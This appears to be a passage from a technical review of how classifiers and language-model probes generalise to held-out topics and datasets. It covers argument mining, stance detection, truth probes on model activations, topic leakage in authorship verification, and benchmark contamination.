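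The best models for each dataset averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79 when trained and tested on the same dataset. When they were tested on other datasets, 97% of the results were lower than that, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, which is about the score from guessing. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the remaining one raised the models' averages to between 0.63 and 0.66. But this also used 16 times as many training sentences, so the improvement may not come from variety alone. The score on UKP fell from 0.79 to 0.70 in this test.

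A held-out topic in UKP changes the subject matter but keeps the same annotation guidelines and kinds of sources, while a held-out dataset can change all three, including what counts as an argument. Eleven of the 17 datasets label claims, while UKP labels evidence or reasoning that supports or opposes a topic. In AEC, the label depends on markers such as "so", "if" and "but". Models trained on AEC scored up to 0.96 on it, while models trained on the other 16 datasets scored at most 0.57. A person who applied UKP's definition perfectly would also get many AEC labels wrong, so this drop is largely due to the datasets defining an argument differently.

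Some of the datasets share topics such as abortion, so a new dataset does not always contain new topics. Testing on a held-out topic shows whether a classifier can apply one project's labels to a new subject. Testing on a held-out dataset instead shows whether those labels match the ones other projects use. A low score on a new dataset doesn't show whether the cause was a difference in topics, labels or something else.

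To investigate what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues removed function words, punctuation and discourse markers such as "because". This cut about half of each sentence and left fragments such as "increase routes people transport easily". The best score on UKP fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, so the models could identify its arguments almost as well from content words alone. On AEC the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59, as one would expect from its labelling rule.

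Models sometimes transferred well to a different subject. Those trained on UKP scored above 0.75 on abstracts of medical papers and on Wikipedia sentences. WRAP, which had extra pre-training on what makes a tweet an argument, transferred better on average than the other three models.

In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) hold out whole tasks as well as topics. Their benchmark has 46 tasks from 33 datasets, and where a dataset had no test set, they made one that shares no topics with the training data. They fine-tuned language models on all tasks but one and found limited generalisation to the remaining task. However, they count each dataset's version of a task separately, and three of the five held-out tasks, including dividing texts into argumentative and other passages, have close counterparts in the training data. For those three, the test is closer to holding out a dataset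 than to holding out a new kind of task.

### Language models with no task training

"Zero-shot" stance detection originally meant testing on topics that were absent from the training data. With current language models, it often means giving the model instructions but no labelled examples. Because this setup has no topics seen in labelled training data to compare with, it can't measure a generalisation gap.

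Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, tested ten models in this way on samples from UKP. GPT-5.2 did best, with a macro-F1 of 77.3 and an accuracy of 78.0%, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. Taking a vote among the answers to the four wordings raised its accuracy to 80.4% and raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 77.2% to 82.1%.

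Small fine-tuned models are still competitive on this corpus. In the 2023 field study, the large version of DeBERTa-v3, with 300 million parameters, scored 78.7 on new UKP topics after prompt-based fine-tuning. Its 1.4-point lead over GPT-5.2 means little because the test samples differ. But training on labelled sentences about other topics evidently made up for the model's small size, perhaps partly by teaching it what the annotators counted as an argument. The prompted models' most common error was to find an argument in a sentence that the annotators had labelled "no argument".

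GPT-5.2's results also varied less across topics. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 3 points between topics, compared with nearly 7 for BERT-base in the 2021 reproduction.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, compared newer models on two other datasets. VAST has English texts about a very wide range of targets (the term for topics in this work), and some of its test targets also appear in its training data. ZS-CSD has Chinese conversations, and none of its test targets appear in its training data. The table shows macro-F1.

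| Model | Training on the dataset | VAST | ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| Jev, a specialised decision model | none | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | none | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | none | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 |

The fine-tuned model was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 on VAST and almost 13 points behind it on ZS-CSD. The conversations in ZS-CSD must be harder for these models, because Jev and Qwen3.8-Flash, which had no training on either dataset, dropped slightly more from VAST to ZS-CSD than the fine-tuned model did. Part of the difficulty seems to be working out whether a reply supports or opposes the target. Jev confused "for" with "against" 373 times, and GPT-5.6 only 35 times. The new targets may also have lowered the fine-tuned model's score, but separating the two effects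 would require its scores on known and new targets within VAST, which Li and colleagues combine into one figure.

Li and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole targets rather than single texts, which accounts for the grouping of texts by target. ZS-CSD has 2,584 test items but only 45 targets. Even so, GPT-5.6's 15-point lead over Jev on that dataset was clearly larger than chance would produce, while the 0.2-point difference on VAST was not.

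All these tests give the classifier a target, but social media posts don't come with a list of targets. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) requires a model to identify the targets in a Chinese post as well as the stance on each. The best fine-tuned model scored 67.0% on identifying targets, and a different model had the best stance F1, 79.3%. A system that has to find its own targets can therefore fail before it classifies any stance.

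## Truth and correctness probes tested on new questions, topics and datasets

Researchers train probes on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, or the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They hope to catch false answers (often called hallucinations) without looking up every fact. A probe that worked only on its training topics would help little with this, because users ask about many other topics.

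### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Collect statements with labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true). For a correctness probe, let the model answer questions and label each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.
2. Run each text through the model without changing the model, and record the vector *h* that one of its layers produces at the last token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Only the last position can draw on the whole text. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, *h* contains 4,096 numbers.
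3. Fit a classifier to the vectors. Poulis and colleagues use P(true) = σ(*w*·(*h* − μ)), where μ is the average training vector and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights *w* are the "truth direction".
4. Test the classifier on vectors from other statements.

Some researchers instead set *w* to the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones, or replace the linear classifier with a small neural network.

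A high score on held-out statements shows only that some feature of the vectors correlates with truth in the kind of statement tested. If every statement has the form "The city of X is in Y", the true ones pair names that often occur together. A probe that detects familiar pairs will then do very well on new cities.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a control to test whether the probe could separate true from false statements by itself, without using anything the model had learned. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the separation comes from what the model learned in training. But a model learns which words occur together as well as which statements are true,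 and the control doesn't show which of these the probes detect.

### Rows from the same item, and questions about the same person

Researchers often build several training rows from one item, and splitting those rows at random can inflate test accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects results from an earlier version of the same paper that used such a split. Its probes use the internal states of Ouro, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, to predict which of two replies a person preferred. In the earlier version, a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. With whole pairs held out, it was right 61.5% of the time.

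The score of a second probe, which labelled each reply separately, rose instead, from 21.75%, far below chance, to 54.9% after the correction. The original score was probably so low because the two replies in a pair follow the same conversation but have opposite labels. A probe that relies on features of the conversation will therefore give the test reply its partner's label, which is wrong. Kirin had taken the gap between the two probes' scores as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has withdrawn that claim.

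*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applies the same correction to probes for correctness. All splits are by question, and the code checks that no question appears on both sides of a split. An earlier version missed one leak because some item IDs came from row numbers, so 195 maths items shared IDs and ended up on both sides. Without these items, a probe that picks the best of several candidate answers scored 0.627 instead of 0.669, though a new rule for ties may explain a little of the drop.

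The main experiment uses logic questions. The probe uses the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, in answers that have not yet stated a conclusion, to predict whether the final answer will be right. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.758, against 0.515 for the probability the model assigned to its own words. To check whether the probe was only detecting hard questions, Kirin generated 1,164 more questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as the length of the proof. The probe scored 0.683 on these and the baseline 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline, from −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

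Comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. In 73 held-out pairs of such answers, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time and the baseline did so 52% of the time, so the probe had picked up more than difficulty. But a classifier that used only counts of words and character sequences in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer came sooner and in only 52% of the rest. It may mostly detect that the model is about to answer early, which on these questions often means answering wrongly. On school maths problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

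Holding out questions doesn't remove every kind of leakage. In an older test on the maths problems, Kirin cut each text at the final-answer line or where the correct number first appeared, whichever came first. The text's length therefore depended on the label the probe had to predict.

Different questions can also be about the same person. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, examined this in ScientistQA, where each question gives facts about a scientist, such as awards and education, and the model chooses between two names. They compared a random split of the questions with a split that holds out people. The table gives AUROC for two detectors of wrong answers, on questions where a separate check showed that the model had the necessary facts. One detector is a probe on the model's activations. The other, their own method, also uses activations, but it removes influential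 keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes.

| Model | Probe, people held out | Probe, random split | Keyword method, people held out | Keyword method, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The random split raised the probe's score by 0.14 to 0.19 and the keyword method's by at most 0.03. With Mistral, the probe scored slightly higher than the keyword method on the random split but far lower on new people.

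The Llama row is the most reliable, because Tong and colleagues write that they did not complete this comparison for Mistral and Qwen, although their table has results for both. The text also gives 0.730 instead of 0.765 for the Llama probe on new people, which would make the effect of the random split larger. Part of the difference between the random-split scores and the scores on new people may come from the testing procedure, since the former come from single test sets and the latter from cross-validation.

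Tong and colleagues then took detectors trained on scientists and tested them, unchanged, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. In two versions of this test, the Llama probe scored 0.68 and 0.75. Its score on new scientists had predicted these results well, but its random-split score of 0.904 was much too high. The keyword method scored 0.93 in both versions, slightly more than on scientists. Tong and colleagues suspect the new questions were easier for it because their subjects are more famous.

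### New topics and negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a model's activations to classify simple statements about six topics, such as cities and animals, as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that linear probes could also separate true statements from false ones, and that these probes worked on other topics and sentence structures. They argued that language models represent truth along the same direction across tasks.

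Bao and colleagues studied this failure in eight Llama models. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added and the labels reversed. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes on Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics, while probes on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on four. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on five, and those on its instruction-tuned version succeeded on all six. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, not in the probes.

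The standard is very low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. But the test is in some respects harsher than one on new facts, because every fact in the test set appears in training with the opposite label. A probe that had memorised facts would therefore score below chance, as Kirin's second probe did.

A simple model shows how a probe can be nearly perfect on affirmative statements and nearly always wrong on negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Following an analysis by Bürger and co-workers from 2024, suppose the activations contain two directions related to truth:

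*h* = μ + τ *t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

The general direction *t*_G separates true from false in every statement. The direction *t*_P does so too, but with its sign reversed in negated statements, as a feature for "these names belong together" would. If a developer trains a probe on affirmative statements by subtracting average vectors, *w* is proportional to *t*_G + *t*_P. On a negated statement its score, apart from a constant, is

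τ (*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = τ (|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²)

The probe still works if *t*_G is longer than *t*_P. If *t*_P is longer, the probe labels true statements false and false ones true. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe performs at chance.

Poulis and colleagues observed this change across the layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and *t*_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers *t*_G explained more than *t*_P.

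An AUROC of 0 therefore means that the early layers separate true from false negated statements almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, whereas 0.5 would mean they do no better than chance. The result also makes the conclusion about weaker models less certain. Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, and for Llama 3.1 8B they used layers 12 and 13, about where the two directions balance. Success on four of six topics may be due more to that choice of layer than to the model.

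Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes scored above 0.5, though "or" was harder in three topics. According to Poulis and colleagues, the same probes carried over less well to the question-answering datasets MMLU and TriviaQA. Those datasets differ from the training statements in topic, format and difficulty, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these.

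### Harder statements and unusual wording

Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically. They wrote six kinds of statement about where cities are, ranging from a single fact to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece", followed by six cities. They also used three kinds of equation, with one, two or three operations. They trained a separate probe for each kind. Probes for one or two facts were almost perfect from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic, or for counting over five or six cities, worked only in later layers. Probes also transferred much less well when statements required a few steps of reasoning. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between the simpler factual tasks.

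All the city statements depend on the same kind of knowledge, so missing facts probably didn't cause the drop. But the harder statements are also longer and have a different form. A control could use equally long lists that don't require counting.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of statements but kept the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, reversed their word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, rather than reusing a probe trained on the original statements, so a low score could not come from a mismatch between training and test wording.

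They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the words a low probability. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, two kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B and a method that asks the model directly all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with other models and on three question-answering datasets, with the steepest drop on MMLU.

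Haller and colleagues found that scores on MMLU still fell when they kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts does not fully explain the drop. For one family of models with public training data, they also counted how often word sequences occurred in that data, and reached the same conclusions as with perplexity. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and possibly less, whereas Bao and colleagues found that larger models did better on negation.

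Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' own representations of truth are brittle. Because they trained new probes, their results are better evidence about the models than an ordinary transfer test would be. The results still don't show that the information is absent. Typos and machine translation also add noise to the activations, and a weaker signal may be harder to learn from the same number of training examples. Some alterations may also have damaged the meaning.

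### From one dataset to another

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. They used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and split TriviaQA by question, with 20,000 questions for training. They chose the layer for each probe using TriviaQA alone.

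Their method tries to remove shortcuts such as answer length. They add the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers, and the probe predicts whether that word is right:

| The model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | agrees |
| correct | False | disagrees |
| wrong | True | disagrees |
| wrong | False | agrees |

The four cases are equally common in training, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself. The next table gives the AUROC of small neural networks trained with these labels and of ordinary ones that predict "correct" or "incorrect" directly.

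| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | four cases | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | four cases | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | four cases | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

The four-case probes did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on a new dataset, even though the ordinary probes had done better on TriviaQA in two of the three models. Every score in the table was higher than the scores from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels, so the probes carried over at least partly in every case.

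It's less clear that removing shortcuts caused the improvement. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A neural network can learn to predict "agrees" when a short answer is followed by "True" or a long one by "False", and "disagrees" otherwise. It will be right 70% of the time from length alone. Bhandari and colleagues mention this possibility. They also note that the two kinds of probe use activations from different positions in the text, and that training ordinary probes at the added word would separate the effects.

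Scores on the training dataset did not reliably show which probe design was best. For Qwen, a probe based on the difference between average vectors was nearly useless on TriviaQA's development data (0.541) but scored 0.672 on PopQA, well above the neural network's 0.573. When Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to 64, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA.

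PopQA scores may also be low because of how the answers are labelled. The dataset's questions are often ambiguous, so models ask for clarification more often, and the automatic labelling counts every such request as a wrong answer.

A change of dataset can lower a detector's score much more than a change of subject, as it did for Tong and colleagues' keyword method. When they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.72 over three models, compared with 0.93 for detectors trained on DROP itself. With Llama, the score on DROP after training on TriviaQA was only about 0.61, although the method had reached 0.93 when it was trained on questions about scientists and tested on questions in the same format about athletes, musicians and buildings.

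### What failed transfer shows

A probe can fail on a new group because the model has no general signal of truth, or because the training data were too narrow to separate that signal from features that happened to occur with it. Haller and colleagues favour the first explanation, as do Bao and colleagues for weaker models. Bhandari and colleagues argue that their probes' success on new datasets rules out the first explanation, but it shows only that some signal transfers. All three of their datasets consist of factual questions, so the probes could be relying on a shortcut that works across them, such as answers about obscure people being wrong more often. A question-only baseline like the one Seo and colleagues used would help to check for such shortcuts, but Bhandari and colleagues don't report one.

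Negation is the clearest case of overly narrow training data. In the model above, a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements has a *w* proportional to *t*_G, because *t*_P cancels out. The general direction is also present in affirmative statements, but training on those alone doesn't favor it over other directions.

Training on many datasets could remove other shortcuts in the same way. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that probes trained on one task failed on others, and that training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer. Bhandari and colleagues cite the same study and a 2026 study by Cho and colleagues as evidence that joint training helps. As with the argument datasets, a fair comparison must keep the total number of examples fixed.

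When a probe fails on a new group, training a fresh probe on that group would often help explain why. If the fresh probe fails too, the model probably lacks the information in a form that this kind of probe can use. Haller and colleagues found this pattern with unusual wording, though their probes got worse rather than failing completely. If the fresh probe succeeds, the information is there, but a single direction may not work for both groups. One does work for negated statements, at least in the middle layers. It is still unclear whether one works for arithmetic. Probes trained on equations work in the later layers, but probes trained on simple facts about cities carry over poorly to arithmetic. Training a probe on both and testing it on a third kind of reasoning would show whether they share a direction that neither kind of training data can isolate alone.

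## When a held-out topic is not new to the classifier

Holding out a topic removes its texts from the training data, but similar texts may remain under another topic label. If a classifier trains on restaurant reviews and the held-out topic is cooking, much of the test vocabulary will also appear in the training data. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, call this topic leakage.

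Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. A good verifier recognises writing style, so a change of topic shouldn't affect it much. Sawatphol and colleagues used fan fiction, in which amateur writers borrow characters from existing works, and treated each source work as a topic. When they chose topics at random and divided them between training and test data, "X-Men: Evolution" went into the training data and "X-Men: The Movie" into the test data. Other splits separated "Star Wars" from "Star Wars: The Clone Wars", and "Batman" from "DC Superheroes". A verifier that relies on character names could do well on such topics without recognising style.

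### How to select dissimilar topics

Sawatphol and colleagues reduce the leakage by keeping only topics that differ from each other:

1. Convert each text into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Average the vectors of all the texts in a topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average cosine similarity to all the others. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction.
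3. For every remaining topic, calculate its similarity to each topic selected so far. Its leakage score is the mean of these similarities multiplied by the highest of them.
4. Select the topic with the lowest leakage score, then repeat step 3 until there are enough topics.
5. Discard the other topics and split the selected ones into folds.

Suppose the method has selected astronomy and cooking, and three candidates remain.

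| Candidate | Similarity to astronomy | Similarity to cooking | Mean | Highest | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| Gardening | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.330 |
| Chess | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.180 |

Chess comes next. If its similarity is 0.25 to restaurants and 0.30 to gardening, the mean falls to 0.45 for restaurants and 0.47 for gardening. The mean alone would now favour restaurants, although restaurants is almost the same topic as cooking. Multiplying each topic's mean by its highest similarity gives 0.41 for restaurants and 0.28 for gardening, so the method selects gardening.

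Sawatphol and colleagues selected 70 of about 4,000 topics this way, and compared the result with five random selections of 70. They tested five verifiers with ten folds. One, the topic-only model, masks the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and compares the remaining content words. The scores are averages of four measures, including F1 and AUROC.

| Verifier | Dissimilar topics | Random topics |
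|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Text compression (PPM) | 0.913 | 0.926 |
| LUAR, a neural network | 0.887 | 0.889 |
| Topic-only model | 0.852 | 0.874 |
| O2D2, a neural network | 0.648 | 0.671 |

The topic-only model's score fell by 0.022, as one would expect if leakage had been helping it. The strongest verifier's score barely changed, so leakage had not inflated it much. Only the topic-only model and the compression method had significantly lower overall scores on dissimilar topics.

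A topic-only score of 0.852 is still high. One possible reason is that two texts by the same author often share subject matter, which can reveal the answer even if the topic is entirely new. Choosing different test topics doesn't remove that shortcut. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, address it in a German benchmark by restricting same-author pairs. Two stories must come from different works, two reviews must discuss different stories, and two forum posts must come from different threads.

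The ranking of the five verifiers also varied less between folds when the topics were dissimilar. The average rank correlation between folds was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for random topics. The difference is small, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. It also rests on a single selection of dissimilar topics, because the method always selects the same topics from the same data. With 100 dissimilar topics, the correlation was 0.84. Sawatphol and colleagues also chose Sentence-BERT over two other ways of representing topics because it gave the most stable rankings, so the 0.92 somewhat overstates the stability.

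Discarding topics is practical with 4,000 of them, but not with the eight in the UKP corpus. A developer with few topics can keep all the data by merging similar topics into a single group, so that all the X-Men stories stay on the same side of the split. When Sawatphol and colleagues tried merging, they got a rank correlation of 0.89, slightly lower than with discarding.

### New authors and new topics

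A verifier can also learn the writing habits of particular authors, so anyone reporting a test on new topics should say whether the authors are new too. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of new topics and new authors in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, using the same kind of fan fiction. They trained BERT and O2D2, the winner of a 2021 verification competition, on several splits. The table gives the average of measures like those above, in per cent.

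| New in the test data | BERT | O2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither authors nor topics | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Authors | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Topics | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| Both | 88.7 | 67.5 |

New authors lowered both systems' scores more than new topics did. Failure to generalise probably doesn't fully explain why O2D2's score collapsed when both were new, because the system scored 80.6 on the development data for the same split. Brad and colleagues suspect a problem in the step that calibrates its output.

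They also examined which words BERT relied on and found that character names mattered most when the topics were known. Replacing each name with its type, such as "person", raised BERT's score from 81.7 to 83.1 on a smaller split with new authors and topics. On posts from a Reddit forum about the darknet, which BERT had not trained on, the same change raised the score from 67.0 to 72.6, evidently because BERT had used names as a shortcut that stopped working outside fan fiction.

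Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, go further by making the topic misleading. They test authorship attribution, picking a text's author from a list of candidates, and switch the candidates' topics between training and test. For example, Ana and Ben might write about politics in the training data and sport in the test data, while Carl and Dee do the opposite. A classifier that attributes Ana's sports article to Carl has probably relied on the topic. If it picks Ben, it has more likely failed to distinguish Ana's style from his. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on this task than simple counts of word sequences.

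Recent language models still perform worse when the subject or kind of text changes. In *GerAV* (2026), another German benchmark, F1 averaged 0.06 higher within a domain than across domains. Kiefer and colleagues got the best results across genres by fine-tuning a language model on a mixture of forum posts, reviews and stories. F1 also fell by up to 0.21 as the time between two texts grew towards ten years, a drop that a split by topic alone would not reveal.

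### Splits that are harder than real use

If topic labels are missing or unreliable, a developer can group texts by their representations in a model. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) did this with two collections of social media posts in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. They fine-tuned a language model to detect hate speech, clustered its representations of the posts, and assigned whole clusters to training or test data. Their harder split starts the test set with the cluster farthest from the others and adds neighbouring clusters until the set has 10% of the posts, while keeping the label proportions the same.

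On the Reddit posts, F1 for hate speech fell from about 82% with a random split to mostly between 0 and 25%. But the same training data were good enough to learn the task. In the second collection, Züfle and colleagues also tested the classifiers on posts they had set aside at random, and the classifiers scored about as high as those trained on a random split.

Since 23.5% of the Reddit posts are hateful, labelling every post as hate speech would give an F1 of 38%. A classifier that does worse than this was probably tested on posts that resemble training posts with the opposite label. The method makes such cases likely, because the model that supplies the representations was fine-tuned on the labels of posts that later become test posts. In a plot of one split, the test posts lay together between the "hateful" and "normal" regions, so they may be borderline cases rather than a new kind of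 hate speech. Clusters from a model without this fine-tuning did not produce splits as hard.

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, compared gentler methods on images. They trained probes to predict attributes of 1,854 concepts, such as whether a thing has four legs, and tested them on concepts held out of training. The table shows F1 minus the score expected from guessing, for SigLIP embeddings. The last column gives a rough measure of leakage, averaged over four models. It is the correlation between how well a probe predicts an attribute and how strongly that attribute is concentrated in one category, such as mammals.

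| How they kept similar concepts together | Score | Leakage measure |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random split) | 45.0 | 0.37 |
| Similar pairs chosen by a language model | 43.7 | 0.36 |
| Concepts with the most similar embeddings | 42.8 | 0.36 |
| Clusters of embeddings | 39.9 | 0.12 |
| Categories labelled by people | 32.1 | 0.06 |

Keeping only the closest matches together hardly reduced leakage. The language model's groups covered 12% of the concepts, so many related concepts were still divided between the training and test sets. Clustering puts every concept in a group and needs no category labels. The split by category had the least leakage, but that explains only part of its low score, because some attributes occur mainly in one category and are hard to learn when that category is held out.

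A split made from one model's representations may also be unfair to that model. Züfle and colleagues found that their splits were hard for all four models but slightly harder for the one that had produced them. Fircă and colleagues made their clusters with Swin-V2. On the resulting split, it lost 8.9 points relative to the random split, while the other three models lost 5.0 to 5.7. But Swin-V2 also lost the most on the split by category, so it may generalise less well.

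A deliberately hard split doesn't represent real use if its test topics are less like the training data than the topics users will bring. A fan-fiction site, for example, will eventually receive stories about another X-Men film, so overlap between X-Men topics is realistic for that site. A developer can check this without labels by collecting some texts from the intended use and measuring whether they are more similar to their nearest training topic than the test topics are. Züfle and colleagues expect their splits to underestimate performance in practice and recommend them only for research. Such a split can expose a weakness, but its score doesn't measure how often that weakness will matter in use.

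### What a language model has already read

All these splits control only the labelled data that a developer uses for the task. A pre-trained language model has already been trained on text about abortion, gun control and electric circuits, so these topics are not new to it even when they are held out of the labelled data.

The test is flawed if the model has trained on the test data, which is called contamination, but not if the model merely knows the subject, because it will have the same knowledge in use. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), on hate speech detection, distinguishes contamination with the texts alone from contamination with both texts and labels. The first is highly likely for datasets taken from public social media, while the second is harder to assess.

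In authorship attribution, a model that has already seen a published text has usually seen the correct label too, because the text usually comes with its author's name. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, with no training on the task, named the right author for 33% of the excerpts in a literary dataset. Holding out some of these books from fine-tuning would not make them new to the model.

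SciEntsBank's test sets have been public since 2013 and the UKP corpus since 2018, so recent models may have been trained on both. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned SciEntsBank's labels, that could partly explain why its gap between held-out answers and held-out questions is small. Wang and Ormerod tested a related model, Claude 3 Haiku, without giving it the question or the reference answer. On held-out questions, Haiku did little better than a rule that always answers "correct", whereas a model that had memorised the label of each student answer should have done much better. This is some evidence that Haiku had not memorised the labels, although the irrelevant examples in its prompt may have hidden some memorisation. Any developer can easily run the same check.

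### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show that its presence changed the score. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure with an experiment on coding tasks. Each task offers four options, and the right one depends on an arbitrary pairing that a model cannot work out from the task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, giving each copy the pairings for a different half of the tasks, and tested both copies on all the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from a copy that was trained on its pairing and one from a copy that wasn't.

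Without exposure, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. So paraphrasing a public test set does not reliably make it new. The size of the effect won't carry over to other tests, because Singh repeated each pairing 32 times in training and chose tasks that general ability could not solve.

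Exposure to some questions can also help a model with others. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that match a test question in content but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP. Standard filters detect shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

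They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed the reworded items into other training data at a realistic rate, accuracy on the half it had not trained on still rose by 10 to 11 points. A related benchmark showed no gain, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it was a weak control. If a language model was trained on SciEntsBank's training questions, the held-out questions may be easier for it in the same way, even if they were not in its training data.

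For text classification, the evidence is less direct. In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote five public test sets with facts from recent news while trying to keep the labels the same. Scores fell substantially on emotion and stance, and the average drop over all five sets was 5.42% for three commercial models and 3.62% for eight open ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons, contamination and the changed wording of emotions and opinions. Errors in the rewriting may be a third, since human checkers judged only 94% to 97% of the new texts accurate. Better evidence would come from having the model label texts that people wrote after its training ended, and comparing its results with those of a classifier that can't have seen the old or the new texts.

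### Tests for contamination

Several methods are meant to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases.

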